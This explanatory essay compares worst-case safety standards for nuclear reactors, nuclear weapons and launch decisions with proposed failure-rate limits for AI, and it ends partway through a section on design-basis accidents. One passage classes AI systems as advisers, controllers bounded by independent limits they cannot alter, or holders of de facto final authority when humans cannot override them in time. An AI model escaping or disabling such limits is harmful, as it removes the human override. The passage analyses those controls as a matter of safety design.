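# Designing for the worst failure: safety standards in nuclear plants, in weapons under human control, and for AI

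## How reactors, nuclear weapons and their controls can fail

Nuclear safety engineers work to prevent accidents in nuclear power plants and nuclear weapons, and to limit the damage when prevention fails. The worst accidents are too rare for engineers to learn their frequency from experience, and too destructive to let even one happen for the sake of learning from it. For about seventy years engineers have therefore relied on worst-case planning, in which they identify the most damaging failure they consider possible, however unlikely it seems, and design the system to survive or contain it. Governments write the results into safety standards.

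Reactors and weapons rely on the same physics but fail in nearly opposite ways. A reactor becomes dangerous if people switch it off and walk away. A stored weapon is dangerous mainly when something happens to it, such as a fire or a plane crash. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. A false report in this system can lead to catastrophe even if every weapon works perfectly. These differences affect which safety methods carry over from one field to another, and whether any suit an artificial intelligence (AI) system with a dangerous function.

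### Why a reactor needs cooling after shutdown

A power reactor splits heavy atoms, mostly uranium, and uses the heat to make steam for a turbine. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by inserting control rods, but they cannot turn off decay heat, the energy that the radioactive fragments of the split atoms keep releasing as they decay.

*Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a U.S. Department of Energy training handbook, puts decay heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. *Decay heat*, from the German nuclear waste regulator BASE, gives a lower starting figure of about 5% in the first seconds. By these figures, a reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts before shutdown still produces 50 to 70 megawatts just afterwards and about 10 megawatts a day later. Ten megawatts can boil away more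 than four litres of water every second.

The slow tail is the awkward part. For rough work the handbook offers a formula with a single half-life, the time in which the heat drops by half:

Q(t) = Q₀ × (1/2)^(t/h)

Q₀ is the heat at shutdown, t the time since then and h the half-life. A fall from 7% to 2% in one hour implies a half-life of about 33 minutes. If that rate continued, the 1,000-megawatt reactor would produce a few millionths of a watt after a day, but the real figure is about 10 megawatts. The formula fails because the core holds hundreds of radioactive substances with different half-lives. The short-lived ones produce most of the heat in the first hour, but the long-lived ones keep the fuel hot for weeks and months, so operators cannot simply wait for it to cool.

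If cooling stops, the water around the fuel boils off, and the exposed fuel heats up until it melts. This severe overheating and melting is called core damage. The Federation of Electric Power Companies of Japan's *Overview of the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station accident* lists the events of the 2011 disaster in order: the water ran out, the fuel grew hotter, large quantities of hydrogen formed, the fuel melted, and then the steel pressure vessels and the containments around them were damaged. Hydrogen is an added hazard because it can explode.

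Most of the equipment that prevents this needs electricity to run pumps or to operate valves and instruments. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) notes that plants generally carry batteries and other backup supplies to cope with a total loss of alternating-current power for between 4 and 72 hours, depending on the plant. Some designs depend less on pumps. In many reactors, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, water can circulate naturally between the core and a heat exchanger and carry away the decay heat, and small pool-type research reactors give little cause for concern.

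### What the containment does

The last physical barrier is the containment building. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, defines it in the glossary entry *Containment building* as the air-tight building around the reactor and any equipment that might otherwise release radioactive products in an accident. It is usually made of steel-reinforced concrete. At Plant Vogtle in Georgia, the walls are nearly four feet thick, according to its operator, Southern Nuclear.

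A containment building's ability to hold pressure matters more than its thickness. When a pipe breaks, hot water under pressure flashes into steam, and the building has to hold that steam without failing. The European Nuclear Society describes a typical containment for a pressurized water reactor as a steel sphere about 50 metres across, with a wall 30 millimetres thick, inside a concrete dome up to two metres thick. The dome protects the sphere from outside impacts. Fast-closing valves seal the pipes that pass through the wall.

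A containment structure cannot hold rising pressure indefinitely. If decay heat keeps making steam and is not removed, the operators may have to vent some radioactive gas to avoid an uncontrolled rupture. So the containment, which is there to guard against a loss of cooling, depends partly on cooling. The IAEA lists control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat and confinement of radioactive material as three separate safety functions, but a failure to remove heat can also cause confinement to fail.

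A safe state is a condition in which a system can be left without causing harm. For a reactor, this is usually cold shutdown, with the water in the reactor below 100°C. Stopping the reaction is not enough to reach it. Operators must also inject coolant, lower the pressure and remove heat, according to TEPCO's *Understanding the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*. Even in cold shutdown, a large reactor cannot simply be left alone, because the heat removal has to continue.

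### Why a stored weapon does not explode

A stored nuclear weapon needs no pumps or operator, and its nuclear material cannot explode as stored. The political scientist Mark Bell told Live Science, in *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?*, that in an implosion weapon, conventional explosives must first crush a hollow sphere of plutonium into a critical mass, which can sustain a chain reaction. The explosives are meant to fire only when an electrical system sends energy to their detonators.

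Designers concentrate on that electrical path. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, describes a barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the critical parts. Switches in the barrier let power through only after receiving particular coded signals. A person has to enter one of the codes, which the weapon does not store. Another signal typically depends on the weapon sensing the motion of its intended flight. A weapon in a bunker therefore lacks the energy and signals it needs to detonate, and nobody has to do anything to keep it that way.

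Accidents are dangerous because they can supply some of what a weapon needs to detonate. Lightning and damaged wiring carry electricity, a fall from an aircraft resembles a deliberate drop, and fire can melt the barrier. In 1961, a single switch prevented a detonation when a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Still, the weapon designer's aim is simpler than the reactor engineer's, because the weapon should end up inoperable whatever breaks.

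A nuclear weapon must always work when properly ordered and never otherwise, a double demand that weapon designers call always/never. Jason Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs many of the safety parts of US weapons, explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* why the two demands conflict. Any feature added to stop an accidental explosion is one more part that could fail and turn the weapon into a dud when somebody means to use it. Leaving out the detonators would satisfy "never", but the weapon would not work. The Department of Defense therefore treats reliability, which concerns what must work, as a different property from safety, which concerns how things fail.

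### Three catastrophes

The characteristic disaster of a power reactor is a radioactive release, but nuclear weapons can cause disaster in more ways. Elise Rowan, in a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), distinguishes accidental detonation, unauthorized launch, accidental launch and miscalculated launch, none of which has ever happened. Preventing unauthorized launch mostly means guarding weapons against people who intend to misuse them, and Rowan considers accidental launch probably the least likely of the four. Accidental detonation and miscalculated launch are the most useful to compare with a reactor release because they place such different demands on a designer.

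An accidental nuclear detonation happens when damage to a weapon or a malfunction inside it sets off a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered. Under US rules, an event counts as a nuclear detonation only if its nuclear energy release exceeds the energy of four pounds of TNT. A serious accident in which the conventional explosives go off and scatter plutonium may therefore not count as one.

In a miscalculated launch, the weapon works correctly, but leaders order a strike because they believe something false, most plausibly that an attack is already on its way. US warning systems have produced such false alarms. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says that if a warning appeared, the President would join an emergency conference with senior officials. According to the think tank Brookings (2020), the President would then give identifying codes and an order, an official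 would generally verify that the order came from the President, and the crews would carry out their own verification before launching. These checks establish whether the order is genuine, but neither they nor the coded switches in a warhead can establish whether the reported attack is real.

| | Radioactive release | Accidental detonation | Strike on false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe state | Cold shutdown, with heat removal continuing | No power or arming signals reach the weapon | No launch order, if the warning is false |
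| Time to intervene | Usually hours, sometimes days | None once the chain reaction begins | Minutes |
| Can the harm be contained? | Often, by the building and by evacuation | No | No |
| Must the system also work on demand? | Cooling must; electricity production can stop | Yes, the weapon must detonate when ordered | Yes, including during an attack |

How much people can do to limit an accident depends on how much time they have. Reactor operators may have hours to find another pump or connect a generator, and the authorities can evacuate the public. Nobody can intervene during a detonation, so all the protection has to be in place before the accident starts. A launch decision falls between these cases and is arguably the worst point at which to rely on a person, who has time to act but perhaps too little time to find out whether the warning of an attack is real.

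The "safe state" entry for command and control is conditional because withholding an order is safe only if the warning is false. Military planners regard paralysis during a real attack as the failure they built the system to prevent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) states that US command systems must operate at all times, including during and after an attack. A president who doubts a warning therefore has no option that is safe in both cases, whereas a reactor operator in doubt can shut down and lose mostly money if the shutdown was unnecessary.

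Bell considers deliberate but rash use of nuclear weapons a much greater danger than accidental or unauthorized use. This is a judgement, because there is no record of such events from which to calculate the risks. If Bell is right, decades of improvements to the weapons themselves have done little to reduce the larger risk.

### What a safety standard consists of

"Safe" has a definite meaning in engineering only when someone has specified a safety target, the conditions under which a system must meet it, the design rules to follow and the evidence required to show that the system meets the target. A safety standard specifies all four.

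A safety target can be a phrase or a number. The legal test for US reactors is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", which the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) contrasts with the elimination of all risk. US nuclear weapons have numerical targets, one of which allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a credible accident causes a detonation before the weapon has received its enabling signals.

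The target applies only under the listed conditions. The Department of Defense divides them into normal environments, which include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit and a container being dropped two inches, and abnormal ones, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike, a shipboard fire or a bullet. In an abnormal environment the weapon no longer has to work, but it still has to be safe. For reactors, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission makes the licensee responsible for identifying a set of events that covers all credible accident sequences. The judgment of which sequences are credible matters a good deal, because a plant may have no protection against an event that its designers left off the list.

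Design rules prescribe features, such as the backup pumps with separate piping in separate compartments that Mary Drouin of the NRC describes in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*. Evidence must then show that the design meets the target, but Weaver concedes that it is extremely difficult, and often impossible, to show by testing that a device is reliable to one in a million. The weapon laboratories therefore combine computer models, physical tests that check the models, and arguments from the design.

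Standards also divide into deterministic and probabilistic rules. The NRC's *Deterministic (probabilistic)* describes a deterministic evaluation as one that considers the consequences of a predetermined, bounding set of accident sequences. In practice, engineers assume that a certain large pipe has broken and one pump has failed to start, then show that the fuel stays below its temperature limit. They do not ask how often such a pipe breaks. A probabilistic evaluation combines the likelihood and consequences of the possible sequences.

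Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its generators fail to start one time in 1,000, and its last cooling system fails one time in 50. Multiplying gives

1/20 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/1,000,000

or one uncooled core per million years of operation from this cause. A deterministic rule could require the generators and the last cooling system without anyone ever working out that figure. The figure itself holds only if the failures are independent. One flood that disables both the generators and the last cooling system makes the multiplication worthless.

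Deterministic and probabilistic rules can both miss a sequence of events that nobody thought of. Deterministic rules are easier to check, while probabilistic ones show where effort is wasted. The NRC weighs the two together in what it calls "risk-informed" regulation, using probabilistic results to reduce excessive caution and to find places where there is too little. Weapon standards combine them differently, setting a probability as the target and relying on design principles for much of the proof that it is met.

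### Three roles an AI can hold

In a Federal Register notice (2023), the NRC defines AI broadly, covering activities from data analysis that supports human decisions to fully autonomous systems. Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) reports that an earlier NRC draft graded systems from Level 1, where human decision-making leads, to Level 4, where machines decide on their own. A scale of autonomy helps sort applications, but for safety it is more useful to know what could stop a wrong output from causing harm. On that basis, an AI can hold one of three roles.

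An adviser supplies information or a recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it. Software that flags a worn pump is an adviser, and so is software that classifies a radar object as a missile. How well the person serves as a barrier against error depends on how much time and independent information they have. An engineer can inspect the pump, but a president with a few minutes to decide may have little besides the warning system's output. An AI with no formal authority could therefore still contribute to a strike based on false information.

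A controller with fixed limits acts without human approval, but separate equipment that it cannot alter restricts what it can do. For example, an AI might adjust the flow of cooling water in a reactor while an independent circuit shuts the reactor down if the temperature exceeds a set value. The limits protect people only if they cover the harmful actions and lead to a safe state. The reactor therefore also needs cooling that the AI cannot switch off.

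A person or system holds final authority if it can take or prevent a dangerous action and no other person or device can overrule it in time. Whether an AI holds final authority depends on how it is connected to the people and equipment around it, not on its software or anyone's formal title, so the same model could be an adviser in one plant and hold final authority in another. If an operator needs ten minutes to override an AI and the damage takes two, the AI holds final authority over that action. An AI that could veto an emergency shutdown would also hold final authority over whether the reactor stops.

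## Setting the failure rate that will be tolerated

Before engineers can call a system safe enough, someone has to decide how often it may fail. Reactor regulators started from the risks people already faced from accidents and cancer, while weapon planners started from the risks of floods and earthquakes. The limits they set measure different things, so they can't be compared directly.

### Reactors: a thousandth of everyday risk

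The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told Congress in 1956 that designers of nuclear reactors should reduce the probability of dangerous accidents to "an acceptable minimum". It did not say what minimum was acceptable. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, there was no method of quantifying the risk of these reactors before 1975. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, two official inquiries told the NRC to explain its safety objectives better. The NRC published its safety goals in 1986.

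The goals themselves are in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life and health, and the risk to society should be no greater than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two "quantitative health objectives" support them:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
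- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

The 0.1% was a judgement. The commissioners thought it low enough that a plant's neighbours would have no special concern, and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Later guidance for new reactor designs expresses the objectives as 1 in 2 million a year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer. Those figures imply that an American's yearly chance of dying was about 1 in 2,000 from accidents and 1 in 500 from cancer:

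0.001 × 1/2,000 = 1/2,000,000

0.001 × 1/500 = 1/500,000

Engineers find it hard to design to these objectives, because a neighbour's risk depends on the wind and the evacuation as well as on the plant. The NRC therefore also uses two figures that describe the plant alone. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of accidents per reactor per year in which the fuel is badly damaged, and its benchmark is 1 in 10,000. Large early release frequency counts accidents in which enough radioactive material to cause prompt harm escapes before the people nearby can leave. Its benchmark is 1 in 100,000. The two fit together if the containment fails in no more than one core damage accident out of ten:

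1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

NRC staff settled on the release figure in 1997, after existing risk assessments suggested that a plant meeting it would also meet the prompt-death objective. One more multiplication shows what that requires:

1/100,000 × 1/20 = 1/2,000,000

The benchmark for large early releases protects the neighbours as long as such a release would kill, on average, no more than one in twenty of the people living within a mile. The real chance of death may be much smaller. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, cites a plant where it was about 1.5 in a million, more than 20,000 times below that limit. For cancer, the core damage benchmark is enough by itself if each core damage accident gives the average person within ten miles no more than a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer.

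The NRC included the core damage figure in a trial version of its safety goals in 1983, left it out of the final statement in 1986 and brought it back in 1990 as a "subsidiary benchmark". In *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, William Travers (2000), then the NRC's senior manager, advised the commissioners against making it a fundamental goal. He warned that the figure could be stricter than the health objectives for most plants and so raise the standard without anyone having decided to raise it.

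None of these numbers is a legal limit. Travers describes the goals as something to strive for, and the NRC does not use them alone to license a plant. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance reports that NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required applicants for new reactors to prove they met the health objectives, but the commissioners rejected that requirement. The revised proposal let applicants propose and justify their own risk measure.

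The objectives also cover only deaths. An accident that killed nobody but left a city uninhabitable could satisfy both. After the Fukushima disaster, NRC staff gave the commissioners the option of exploring a separate policy on property damage. The commissioners chose instead to update the guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and said in 2013 that economic consequences should not have the same regulatory standing as public health and safety.

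### Weapons: as often as an earthquake

In 1955 a US Army study listed the major American disasters of the previous fifty years, worked out the size of nuclear explosion that would have done similar harm, and plotted how often disasters of each size occurred. The reasoning was that the country had survived those disasters, so it could survive accidental nuclear explosions at a similar rate. No copy of the study seems to be publicly available, but the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) gives its results and builds on them.

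Weaver summarizes the tolerated rates as 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs, but these labels are loose. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, traced the first figure to weapons above 10 megatons (10 million tons of TNT) and the second to weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons. The limit was 1 in 20,000 for bombs of 1 to 10 megatons, which would also be hydrogen bombs, and 1 in 20 for the smallest weapons.

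These rates applied to all the weapons of a given size in the country combined. To give designers a limit for a single weapon, the 1957 report divided each national rate among the weapons in an assumed stockpile, and assumed each weapon would last ten years. For most weapons in storage, the limit was about 1 in 10 million over the weapon's lifetime.

The 1957 report acknowledged the method's faults. It noted that the public treats an earthquake as tragic but unavoidable, and would blame "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists for a nuclear accident. Commanders might also mistake an accident for an attack and retaliate. For weapons held ready for use, including bombs on waiting aircraft, the report considered allowing accident rates ten times higher, reasoning that a country that wants to be able to retaliate must accept some risk. At those rates, an accidental explosion among the smallest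 weapons was almost certain within ten years, so the report lowered the figure.

By the 1960s, different agencies were quoting probabilities without agreeing on what they measured. According to Weaver, some assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident. A figure might apply to one weapon or to all of them, and to a year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, fixed the definitions. The Walske criteria limit the probability of a nuclear detonation before the weapon has received its pre-arm signal, an early step in deliberate use, to:

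- 1 in a billion per weapon lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- 1 in a million per accident or exposure to abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire.

Walske also required the chance of a nuclear detonation to be below one in a million if the conventional explosives go off at a single point, as they might in a crash. Weaver writes that essentially the same standards apply today.

The two numerical limits cover only malfunctioning components. The criteria give no figure for human error, which the 1957 report had guessed would cause about ten times as many accidental detonations as component failure.

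### Why the units matter

Failure limits can be compared only when they are in the same units, so a limit of 1 in a billion isn't necessarily 100,000 times stricter than a limit of 1 in 10,000. A limit per reactor-year allows more accidents in total as the number of reactors grows, while a limit per lifetime must be divided by the length of that lifetime to get a yearly rate.

Engineers often state the reliability of standby equipment per demand, meaning each time it is needed. Suppose a backup generator fails to start one time in 1,000. If the plant loses outside power once in 20 years, the generator will fail when needed once in 20,000 years on average. If the plant loses outside power every year, that will happen once in 1,000 years. Similarly, a limit that applies "given an accident" does not limit how often accidents happen.

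For American reactors, the sum is short. The United States has 94 operating power reactors, and if every one sat exactly at the core damage benchmark, then

94 × 1/10,000 = 0.0094 per year

or one core damage accident in about 106 years. The chance of at least one in any 40-year period would be about 31%. This is the rate that the benchmark permits and not a forecast. In 1981 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, had started from the other end. It proposed the same 1 in 10,000 so that an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen about once in several decades across the fleet it expected. If the present fleet quadrupled, the interval would fall to about 27 years, with every plant still meeting the benchmark.

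The table converts the main limits in the same way. The 5,000 weapons, their 30-year lives and the one accident a year are assumptions for illustration.

| Limit | Applies to | Assumed fleet | Average interval permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, 1 in 10,000 | Each reactor-year | 94 reactors | 106 years |
| Large early release, 1 in 100,000 | Each reactor-year | 94 reactors | About 1,060 years |
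| Walske, normal conditions, 1 in a billion | Each weapon lifetime | 5,000 weapons, 30 years each | 6 million years |
| Walske, abnormal conditions, 1 in a million | Each accident | One accident a year | 1 million years |
| 1955 study, above 10 megatons, 1 in 100,000 | Each year, all such weapons | Already a national total | 100,000 years |

On these assumptions, accidents account for most of the weapon risk, even though they are rare. Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960. At three a year, the permitted interval would shrink to about 330,000 years without any change to the weapons. Having fewer accidents therefore helps as much as improving the design. The day after a bomber carrying four nuclear weapons crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock.

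### No number for a mistaken launch

The Walske criteria do not cover a launch ordered through miscalculation, in which every component of the weapon may work as designed. No published US standard appears to set a tolerable probability for such a launch. The Department of Defense requires safety rules and procedures for each weapon system, and the Secretary of Defense approves the rules, but these rules and procedures are not numerical limits on the probability of failure.

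Hellman tried to fill the gap by applying the method of the 1950s to nuclear deterrence as a whole. Natural disasters kill roughly 500 Americans a year. If an all-out nuclear war would kill 100 million, then keeping the expected deaths at the same level gives

500 / 100,000,000 = 1/200,000 per year

In a short version for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman estimates from a preliminary analysis that the actual risk is at least 100 times higher, and possibly 1,000 times.

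The estimates of actual risk are the weak part of the argument. Hellman reports that most people, when asked how long deterrence will last, find 10 years too short and 1,000 too long, which leaves 100 as the nearest power of ten, but this figure rests on guesses. For the separate risk of nuclear terrorism, Hellman cites former Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, who called the use of nuclear weapons in some ten-year period "very possible", and converts this to about 10% a year. Even a 50% chance over ten years would be only about 7% a year, and Kissinger was not speaking only of terrorists. The premise is also questionable, and Hellman does not necessarily accept it. People may reasonably want much stronger protection from one event that kills 100 million than from many that kill a few hundred each.

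Hellman also seems to have misread the 1957 report and so understated the case. Dividing 500 deaths by the 1 in 100,000 limit implies that a single large bomb would kill 50 million people, which Hellman calls ridiculous and a possible sign of sloppy work. But the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project says its peacetime rates are about a tenth of the natural disaster rate. With that correction, the implied toll is 5 million, and the tolerable risk of all-out war falls to 1 in 2 million a year.

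Hellman's main conclusion holds as long as the real risk is above 1 in 200,000 a year, so it does not depend on a precise estimate. Nearly eighty years without a nuclear war are far too few to show that the risk is lower than that.

### Fixed limits against cost

An owner who has met a fixed limit has no reason to spend more on safety, even if a cheap valve would halve the remaining risk. Regulators can instead require the owner to keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means until the next improvement would cost too much for the safety it adds. They then have to put a price on safety, and that price can determine whether an improvement is required.

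In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety proposed combining risk limits with a cost test. Each risk would have an upper limit and a lower goal, and even plants that met the other criteria would make further improvements costing up to $1 million per delayed cancer death avoided, or $5 million per early death avoided. The NRC's 1982 draft valued each person-rem avoided, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed, at $1,000, while the Atomic Industrial Forum had wanted $100. A new valve that would avert 300 person-rem over a plant's life is worth $300,000 at the NRC's price and $30,000 at the Forum's.

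In 1983 the commissioners removed the duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably achievable" from the goals, and told staff to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives. In 1986 they also dropped the dollar figure from the statement. Their advisers had worried that cost-benefit analysis might become the main factor in safety decisions.

The NRC still considers cost under its "backfit" rule, which governs changes to existing plants. As Travers describes the rule, the NRC must order any change needed for adequate protection. Adequate protection has no numerical threshold. The NRC can generally order other changes only if they would increase safety substantially and justify their cost. It may not impose a change that passes neither test.

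*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable". Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. This shows that a fixed limit can be combined with a continuing duty to reduce risk. There is still disagreement about how much operators should have to spend on reducing it and at what level of risk the duty should end.

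Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer at EPRI, argued in 1981 that owners would often demand more safety than the public did in order to protect their investment, which a core melt would ruin. But he accepted that regulators would still have to require features that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings and remote sites.

### Numbers proposed for AI

AI developers mostly work without a tolerated failure rate. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they usually rely on capability thresholds, levels of performance at which they promise extra safeguards. A threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a dangerous virus. This doesn't specify how likely an attack is or how many people it would kill. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk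 estimate. In one arrangement it proposes, regulators would compare each developer's estimate with a preset limit. The paper leaves the choice of limit to policymakers.

The few available figures differ widely. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of a 10% annual limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That would permit such damage about once a decade. In the interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a limit between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion on the chance of human extinction. NDTV reported that Russell urged governments at a 2026 summit in India to set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

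Russell's derivation is shaky. It starts from a tolerable meltdown rate of 1 in 10 million a year, a thousand times stricter than the NRC's core damage benchmark. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but the same article quotes technology executives who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 25%, at least ten million times his limit. Those estimates, however, cover catastrophes in general and specify no time period.

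The NRC's health objectives also imply a limit. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens. Applying the prompt-death objective to that risk gives a limit of 1 in 2 million a year. This is 50 to 500 times looser than Russell's range if Russell's figures are also yearly, and it gives no extra weight to the loss of everyone at once or of future generations. It is still far below the executives' estimates.

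A limit on AI failures would need a unit, such as failures per request or per model-year. One AI model can run as many copies at once, so a limit of one failure per billion requests would still allow about one failure a day if the model handled a billion requests a day. With a limit per model-year, the total number of failures allowed would rise whenever a developer released another model.

Experts at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris objected that the risks of advanced AI are hard to estimate because the technology is new, changes constantly, has little accident history and can serve almost any purpose. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it, according to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The reply is only partly convincing. Nuclear regulators began early, but thirty years passed between the Atomic Energy Commission's "acceptable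 minimum" and the 1986 goals, and the method of calculation became available only midway through that period. Even for reactors, the NRC has advised caution about calculated core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000, because the analysis may have left events out, and Russell's limit is at least a thousand times lower than that.

Many developers avoid an absolute limit by judging marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticizes them for choosing inconsistent baselines. If the baseline is whatever models are already available, each release can pass because it adds only a little risk, while total risk keeps rising.

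It also matters who chooses the tolerable failure rate. The summit participants warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it. Government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts, participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) draws on Starr's work to argue that society has to agree on a tolerable risk first, and that the promoters of AI have replaced such agreement with the logic of an arms race and lowered the standard.

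Some people want outright prohibitions, or red lines, for the worst harms instead of a tolerated rate, like those in the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. A red line avoids stating how many catastrophes are acceptable, but someone still has to determine when a developer has crossed it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points to "meaningful uplift", a phrase for the help an AI might give someone making a biological weapon. The concern is real, but regulators cannot enforce the phrase consistently without a number attached to it.

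## Choosing the worst accident to design for

To decide how high to build a sea wall or how many pumps to install, engineers must choose particular accidents the plant should survive, because a tolerable failure rate is not enough to settle such details. Nobody can list every way a reactor might fail, so designers pick a few severe accidents and argue that a plant able to survive those will survive milder ones too.

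### From the worst possible accident to the worst credible one

In the 1950s the US government needed to know how much liability insurance the new nuclear industry would require. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740. Otway's 1970s article *Nuclear Power Plant Safety* describes the method. The researchers imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 50 km from a city of a million people. They assumed that radioactive material had escaped, without asking what could have released it, and calculated the harm under three sets of assumptions about the weather, the size of the release and other conditions.

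The results ranged from no deaths to 3,400, from no injuries to 43,000, and from 18 to 150,000 square miles of contaminated property. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* puts property damage at up to $7 billion and says a 1965 update raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion.

WASH-740's worst case, published in 1957, assumed that half of the reactor's fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms, would reach the open air in bad weather. Otway reports that experts had come to think no real accident could release nearly that much. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine released close to that share of the substances that evaporate most easily, although that reactor had no full containment building. The AEC called a catastrophe extremely unlikely, but WASH-740 did not properly calculate the probability.

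Insurers could use such figures, but they were little help to designers, because the worst case assumed that the design had failed. Drouin quotes the study's statement that a destroyed core would not endanger the public "unless two additional lines of defense were also breached". Designers needed a hypothetical accident that would test those defences.

The AEC's siting rules of 1962 used a milder case, the maximum credible accident. Engineers assumed the core had melted and released all its inert radioactive gases, half its iodine and 1% of its solid fission products into the containment building. They also assumed the building stayed intact and leaked only at its design rate. The site had to be large enough that a person at its boundary would receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body in the first two hours, a dose too small to cause radiation sickness in most people.

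Bigger reactors undermined this reasoning in the mid-1960s. A larger molten core gives off more decay heat and might melt through the floor of the containment or burst it, so engineers could no longer assume that the containment would hold if the core melted. The AEC responded by demanding better emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. Designers now had to control a less severe accident, a broken pipe with the emergency cooling at least partly working, even though the larger reactors could do more harm.

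Engineers now call such a case a design-basis accident. To be licensed, a plant must be shown to withstand it under pessimistic assumptions. A beyond-design-basis accident is more severe than any the plant's safety systems were designed to handle. US siting calculations still assume a large release into the containment, but the specifications for safety equipment come mainly from the design-basis accidents.

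### The large pipe break

The best-known design-basis accident starts when the largest pipe in a reactor's cooling circuit breaks completely and water pours out of both ends. Otway contrasts this with the failure engineers expected, a crack in a large pipe or a break in a smaller one, followed by a shutdown and a repair. In the assumed accident, the pressure collapses, and most of the water flashes to steam and escapes within about half a minute. The loss of water stops the chain reaction, but the fuel still produces decay heat, so the emergency pumps have to refill the reactor vessel before the fuel gets too hot.

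Next, the analyst assumes that the plant has lost outside power, so the pumps must wait for the diesel generators to start. The analyst then adds one more fault under the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety function to work even when any one of its components has failed. The analyst has to pick the component whose loss does the most damage. This is often a diesel generator, because all the pumps it powers stop with it.

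The remaining pessimism is in the numbers that go into the calculation. Otway's comparison includes these:

| Input | Realistic assumption | Pessimistic assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power before the break | 100% or less | 102% or 105%, depending on reactor type |
| Decay heat | Best estimate | Above the best estimate |
| Emergency water entering the broken loop | Some of it cools the fuel | All of it is lost (pressurized water reactors) |
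| Flow from the pumps | Above the design rate | At the design rate |
| Fuel | Rods at a range of temperatures | The hottest single rod |

These margins multiply. US rules of the 1970s told analysts to add 20% to a standard estimate of decay heat. With the extra 2% of starting power, the heat to be removed is

1.02 × 1.20 = 1.224

or about 22% more than the standard estimate. The pumps meanwhile get less credit. Imagine a plant with two sets of emergency pumps, each feeding four cooling loops. One set fails with its generator, and a quarter of the water from the other runs out through the broken loop:

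1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8

Three-eighths of the installed pumping capacity must therefore cope with 22% more heat.

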